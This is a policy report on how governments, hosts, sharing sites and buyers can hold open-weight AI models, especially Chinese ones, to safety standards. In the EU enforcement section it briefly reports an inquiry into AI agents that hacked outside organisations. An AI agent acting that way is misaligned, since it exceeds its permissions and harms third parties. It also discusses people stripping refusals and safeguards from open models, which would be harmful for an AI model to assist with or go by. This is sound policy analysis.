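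Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the approval mainly concerned the transfer of the technology itself.

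The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. The temporary registration lasts until they publish one, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The ministry took about six months to complete the previous revision, publishing the draft on 2 January 2025 and adopting it in July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the new controls would take effect in spring 2027.

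The draft has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing very capable models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after registration became compulsory, and AISI found it about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. So far, the promise of simplified licences has mattered more than the restrictions, but that may change. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's embrace of open models.

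### Is the draft about safety or about keeping technology at home?

Both motives seem to be present. The Commerce Ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft controls cover AI-driven malicious code, AI-assisted searches for software flaws, and methods of modifying dangerous microbes.

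Much of the rest of what China is considering has little to do with danger. The same draft restricts AI chip designs and ways of making solar cells. It can also restrict a large model because it ranks high globally in performance, use or efficiency, though a popular or efficient model is not necessarily dangerous. The July talks also covered foreign takeovers and whether overseas factories should make chips designed by Chinese companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflects a wish to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

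The treatment of hosted services is consistent with wanting to prevent misuse or to keep technology at home, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and keep the weights secret. Neither motive explains the treatment of open source, since a government worried mainly about misuse would be strictest with published weights, and one that wanted to keep its technology at home would not make publication easier. The simplified licences make more sense as a way to keep Chinese models popular.

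For safeguards, the motive matters less than what officials check. If the ministries looked only at data and ownership, they might license a model that could help make a biological weapon because its developer had trained it on public data. Requiring tests for such abilities could let them use the same licensing system to block dangerous models.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the month Xi visited the White House, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, AsiaOne reports.

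An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and the American government needed to explain that it had not ordered the attack. The channel sets no standard for what developers may publish, but it could make a later agreement easier, because governments, like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, can respond to a rival's caution only if they can see it. News of accidents gives them only a partial view, so governments would also need to share test results to see whether a rival's developers test their models properly.

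### Has any developer moved to escape the rules?

There is no clear case of an open-model developer moving to another country to escape AI safety rules. Abiri cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation became too strict, but the company stayed. Anthropic warned the US government in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of an energy shortage rather than safety rules.

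Only one of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions for a race is met, and only partly. Some governments have adjusted their policies with foreign competition in mind, but developers have not moved between jurisdictions in response to their rules. Competition between governments therefore differs from competition between ship registries, where owners do change flags.

The closest example is Manus, a Chinese AI startup with ties to Meta that is known for its agents rather than open models. As of July 2026, Chinese authorities were investigating whether its efforts to leave China had broken export control law, according to FDD. Leaving could soon become harder for other developers because the registration rule already covers transferring ownership or control of technology to foreign entities.

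## Can anyone hold open models from abroad to a minimum standard?

No one can hold an open model the way port inspectors hold a foreign ship until its owner repairs it, because anyone who has the model's file can copy it. But besides wide distribution, most developers also want customers, hosting partners, chips and government contracts, and others can withhold any of these.

### The EU's reach over foreign developers

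The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, uploading a model to a public site for download counts as placing it on the market, so a Beijing startup can come under the Act without opening a European office.

Developers normally have to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), open-source developers are exempt from providing certain technical documentation and information for downstream companies, but not from adopting the copyright policy. They must still publish the summary of training data.

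The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that make larger users get separate permission. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate their own agreement with the company (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

More importantly, the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

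A threshold based on computing power can miss capable models that took relatively little of it to train. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The much larger K3 is more likely to exceed it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify the designation itself.

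### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

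According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers of open models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office expects developers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. But a signature gives outsiders a commitment they can hold a company to, and the companies that publish most of the leading open models had not signed.

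### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

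The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received one, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Commission said the recipients came from different regions but did not publish the full list, so Chinese developers of open models may be among them.

The publicly known cases concern closed models, and the European Commission has not announced any action against an open one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

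In September a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply with a recall by switching a model off for European users, but Moonshot could take down only its own copy of K3, not the copies that others have downloaded.

Timing also weakens the regulation of open models. The duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, and it is unclear how far they cover a model still in internal testing. Placing an open model on the market usually means publishing its weights, and withdrawing the model no longer works after that. The regulator's clearest powers therefore begin too late to recall the model and are more useful for influencing the developer's next one.

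The fine may not deter a small foreign developer much. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million. The Commission may also struggle to collect the fine if the company has no property in the EU.

### Licences that leave Europeans out

A developer that doesn't want to follow European rules can exclude users in Europe through its licence. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has done this with some of its Hunyuan models. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model from 2024, forbids use in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

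Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based mainly there. All the Llama 4 models it released were multimodal. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on Llama 4. Safety rules may have had little to do with the restriction. When Meta had held back multimodal models before, it blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its complaints then were largely about data protection.

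These clauses do not stop people from downloading the models. Someone in Lyon can ignore Tencent's licence and download the same file as someone in Singapore, and Tencent has little reason to pursue the violation.

Leaving the European market on paper can therefore cost an open-model developer very little. Suppose that following the AI Act would cost a developer €5 million a year. If it earns €50 million from Europeans who use its hosted service, it will comply. If it only gives the weights away, it earns nothing directly from them, and it can save the €5 million by excluding Europeans in the licence. The American newspapers that blocked European readers after the GDPR made a similar calculation, but they lost those readers, whereas a licence term may not stop Europeans from using the model.

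Respectable companies are more likely to follow licences, because their lawyers read them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it can leave a small startup responsible for testing a model it didn't train. Most startups would presumably choose another model, so the original developer would lose some popularity.

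Europe has more leverage over developers that sell access to models on their own servers. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek R1. But Sharma notes that Moonshot's revenue from its hosted service has reportedly tripled since it released K3, and a company that earns more this way has more to lose from an EU restriction.

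### Sites that share models

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, so its decisions reach far more users than any single licence does. It can remove a model, or make users identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading. Its rules forbid some harmful content, but people have published thousands of models there with the refusals deliberately removed. Hugging Face could be stricter by requiring test results for the largest models, or by no longer recommending models that lack them.

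However, users can move to another site. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had since uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. Alibaba also runs a large model-sharing site in China, ModelScope, which would have little reason to enforce a Western standard.

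People can also share models without any site's permission. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week someone had posted it as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. Mistral later used torrents to publish its own models.

Stricter rules on Hugging Face would still make a dangerous model harder to find and harder to download by accident. For example, a programmer looking for a customer-service model is unlikely to search for torrents. The main objection is that one private company would decide what researchers everywhere may study, and it might remove uncensored models that people use for legitimate security work.

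### Cloud hosts and the cost of hardware

The largest open models need expensive hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot described it as the largest open model at the time, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, as in many compressed models, K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory just to store its parameters. That would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and in practice a user would probably want three servers with eight chips each, which few people own.

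Many users pay a host to run an open model, and the host can restore the system-level safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as companies that can host Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers rely on firms that provide access to models and abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims.

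Companies that host open models compete on price, and filters cost money and annoy some customers. A host has little reason to be strict if a rival runs the same weights without restrictions. This could be a separate race to the bottom, and foreign developers can't prevent it by training their models carefully. A common minimum standard for hosts would help, and a government could enforce it within its borders because data centres are harder to move abroad than model files.

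Moonshot's licence could help too. If large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, the company could require them to monitor for hacking as a condition. Moonshot appears to have written the agreement clause to earn money, but it shows that an open-model developer can keep some control over the biggest hosts.

The price of chips is less of a barrier than it seems, because people can rent them. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 24 chips cost $720 for ten hours. A company that rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer is running, and reading customers' data to find out would alarm those, such as hospitals and banks, that handle sensitive records. The company could check identities and payment details, but a gang can use stolen ones or rent from a company in a country that doesn't require these checks.

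Many dangerous tasks may not need the largest models. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which is probably smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, slightly outscored it on Moonshot's hacking test. Hedlin points out that some open models run on personal devices. If smaller models keep improving, hosts will see less of what people do with them.

### Where export controls can and cannot work

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on AI work "only at the right chokepoints". Hosted services are one such chokepoint. When the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

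Even there, the control was hard to keep. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes this to comparable capabilities remaining available elsewhere, which applies the marginal-risk argument to a restriction instead of a release.

A government can also control weights before they are published, but only if the developer is within its reach. Washington could require a licence for American open models, and Beijing may do so for Chinese ones, but neither can require one for the other's. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. The objection about misuse at home seems right if a licence only limits who may receive the weights abroad, but it is weaker if the government makes safety tests before publication a condition of the licence.

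The United States has the most influence over Chinese developers through chips, since it can restrict sales of the hardware they need for training. Developers can evade these restrictions by using chips in another country. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* recounts that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in July that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

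Chip controls also slow down careful and careless developers alike, and may make safeguards worse. A developer with fewer chips has less computing power to spare for safety testing and, like Moonshot with K3, more reason to let others host its model.

American companies can limit what foreign developers learn from their models. Zhou writes that Anthropic, for example, now stops users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could reveal the model's reasoning. If such measures work, they will slow the spread of capabilities to open models, but they won't add safeguards to those models.

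### Should the United States ban Chinese models?

In July the US government considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. SiliconANGLE says this would effectively have barred American companies from using the models without a licence. That may overstate the effect on weights that are already public, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a blacklisted company. Paying the company or working with its engineers would be much riskier than running a model downloaded earlier.

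A direct ban on downloading would be clearer but might be illegal, as Sharma notes. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech under the U.S. Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

A ban would also take useful tools away from people who obey it. Uren (2026) opposes a ban in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* because Chinese open models are cheap, run on the user's own hardware and have proved good at security work. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

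A safety standard for all models would avoid some of this damage. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Enforcing this on a foreign developer would require some penalty, such as losing access to American hosts or government customers.

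Sharma wrote in September that the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If hosts were liable simply because a model was Chinese, they would drop it, and some users would move to foreign hosts or run it themselves without monitoring. A rule that made hosts liable for negligence, whatever the model's origin, would give them a reason to add filters. But courts would have to decide what a careful host does, and small hosts might leave the business before the standard was clear.

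### Governments as customers

A government's right to refuse a model is clearest when the government is the customer. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through purchasing, such as those covering Pentagon systems and federal contracts. The annual defence bill passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The House chairs' report in November 2026 recommended also barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

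These rules can reach beyond government offices, because a software company that sells to both the Pentagon and hospitals may prefer to build one product on one model. The Brussels effect works the same way, except that here the government sets the rule as a customer rather than as a regulator. But a company can easily keep a second model for its other customers, so the effect outside government will probably be modest.

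A rule based on the developer's country does little to improve safeguards, because it rejects every Chinese model and accepts every American one regardless of how safe they are. Moonshot's decision to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would not change how the Pentagon treats the model. Such a rule may be acceptable for preventing espionage, where the concern is who made the model. For preventing misuse, a published list of models that passed or failed the same tests would work better, because it would give developers a reason to improve, as the port authorities' lists do for ship registries. Sharma similarly favours inspecting both open and closed models.

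Supporters of early bans often compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which the United States let into its networks and then had to remove. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later. Many companies can switch AI models almost immediately, which weakens the comparison. Sharma thinks dependence could still grow because models come with chips, cloud services and training, and because users want the developer's next release.

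That wish for the next release also gives buyers some power. Buyers can't make Moonshot recall K3, but large customers could refuse to use its successor until somebody has tested it.

### Offering American developers something in return

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection to laboratories that agree to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. It argues that many developers build on Chinese models because American releases are irregular and hard to plan around.

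The plan would raise standards through its independent evaluation, since no developer could claim the benefit by grading itself. The objection is that a schedule puts pressure on the evaluators. If a model is due in March and fails in February, the laboratory, its customers and politicians worried about China will all want it to pass anyway. The plan would also add capable weights to those already in circulation, and foreign developers would not have to match its tests.

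Hedlin proposes that the government pay a total of tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet performance and safety criteria. It would pay only on delivery and would not take shares in the companies. Agencies that need to run models themselves would prefer secure American open ones. Companies with closed models could sell American open-model developers the right to distil those models.

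This would change Chinese developers' standards only indirectly. If American models were as cheap and capable and also safer, buyers could switch to them, and Chinese developers might improve their safeguards to compete. Hedlin also hopes that American researchers would develop safeguards that are hard to remove and share them with China. If both countries had leading open models, an agreement would require similar concessions from each. If the other country had no such models, Beijing might see its proposal as an attempt to cripple China's industry.

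The effect of government payments would depend heavily on the criteria for receiving them. If the government paid for high refusal rates, developers could collect the money for refusals that users would remove within days. It would have to test models after experts had tried to strip their safeguards and retrain the models for harm, and nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that reliably survive this. Paying for performance as well would make capable open models appear sooner. Selling distillation rights has a similar problem, because distillation copies a model's skills more easily than its safeguards.

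Subsidising the tests and the research is easier to justify than subsidising the models themselves. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could use durable safeguards, and funding them would not require the government to decide how capable the next open model should be. But Hedlin could fairly reply that buyers won't leave Chinese models until they have a good alternative. Just Security makes the related point that governments, universities and startups that can't afford to train their own models will build on somebody else's open ones.

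### Who can be reached

Gatekeepers have much more influence over people who want to stay within the law than over people who don't.

| Who wants to use the model | Who can refuse them something | How they could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A casual user of an app or website | App stores, regulators and the company running the service | Use another service, or run a small model on a laptop |
| A company that pays a host | The host, the EU and customers that set conditions | Change hosts, or run the model itself |
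| A company with its own servers | Government customers, and developers through their licences | Ignore the licence and risk a lawsuit or a lost contract |
| An amateur criminal | Sharing sites, and hosts that monitor use | Download an uncensored copy, or buy access from an illicit reseller |
| A well-funded gang or a foreign intelligence agency | Almost nobody, once the weights are public | Keep a private copy and run it on its own or rented machines |

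Companies that use open models rarely have a strong reason to evade a minimum standard. A hotel chain loses little by replacing one customer-service model with another, so a rule from a host or a large customer can be enough to make it switch. If many companies switch, developers lose popularity and hosting revenue, which gives them a reason to test their next model better.

Casual users are also easy to influence, because most people use whatever model their app provides. If the popular services filter requests for help with malware, a curious teenager will usually have to learn how to find and run another model, and that extra effort probably prevents some harm.

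A determined group of attackers needs only one copy of a model and one place to run it. Closing an account or removing a download page may delay the group by a day or force it to use a weaker model, and either can help defenders. But no host, customer or European regulator can take back weights the group has already saved. The developer and its own government have the best chance of stopping the group, but only before the developer releases the weights.
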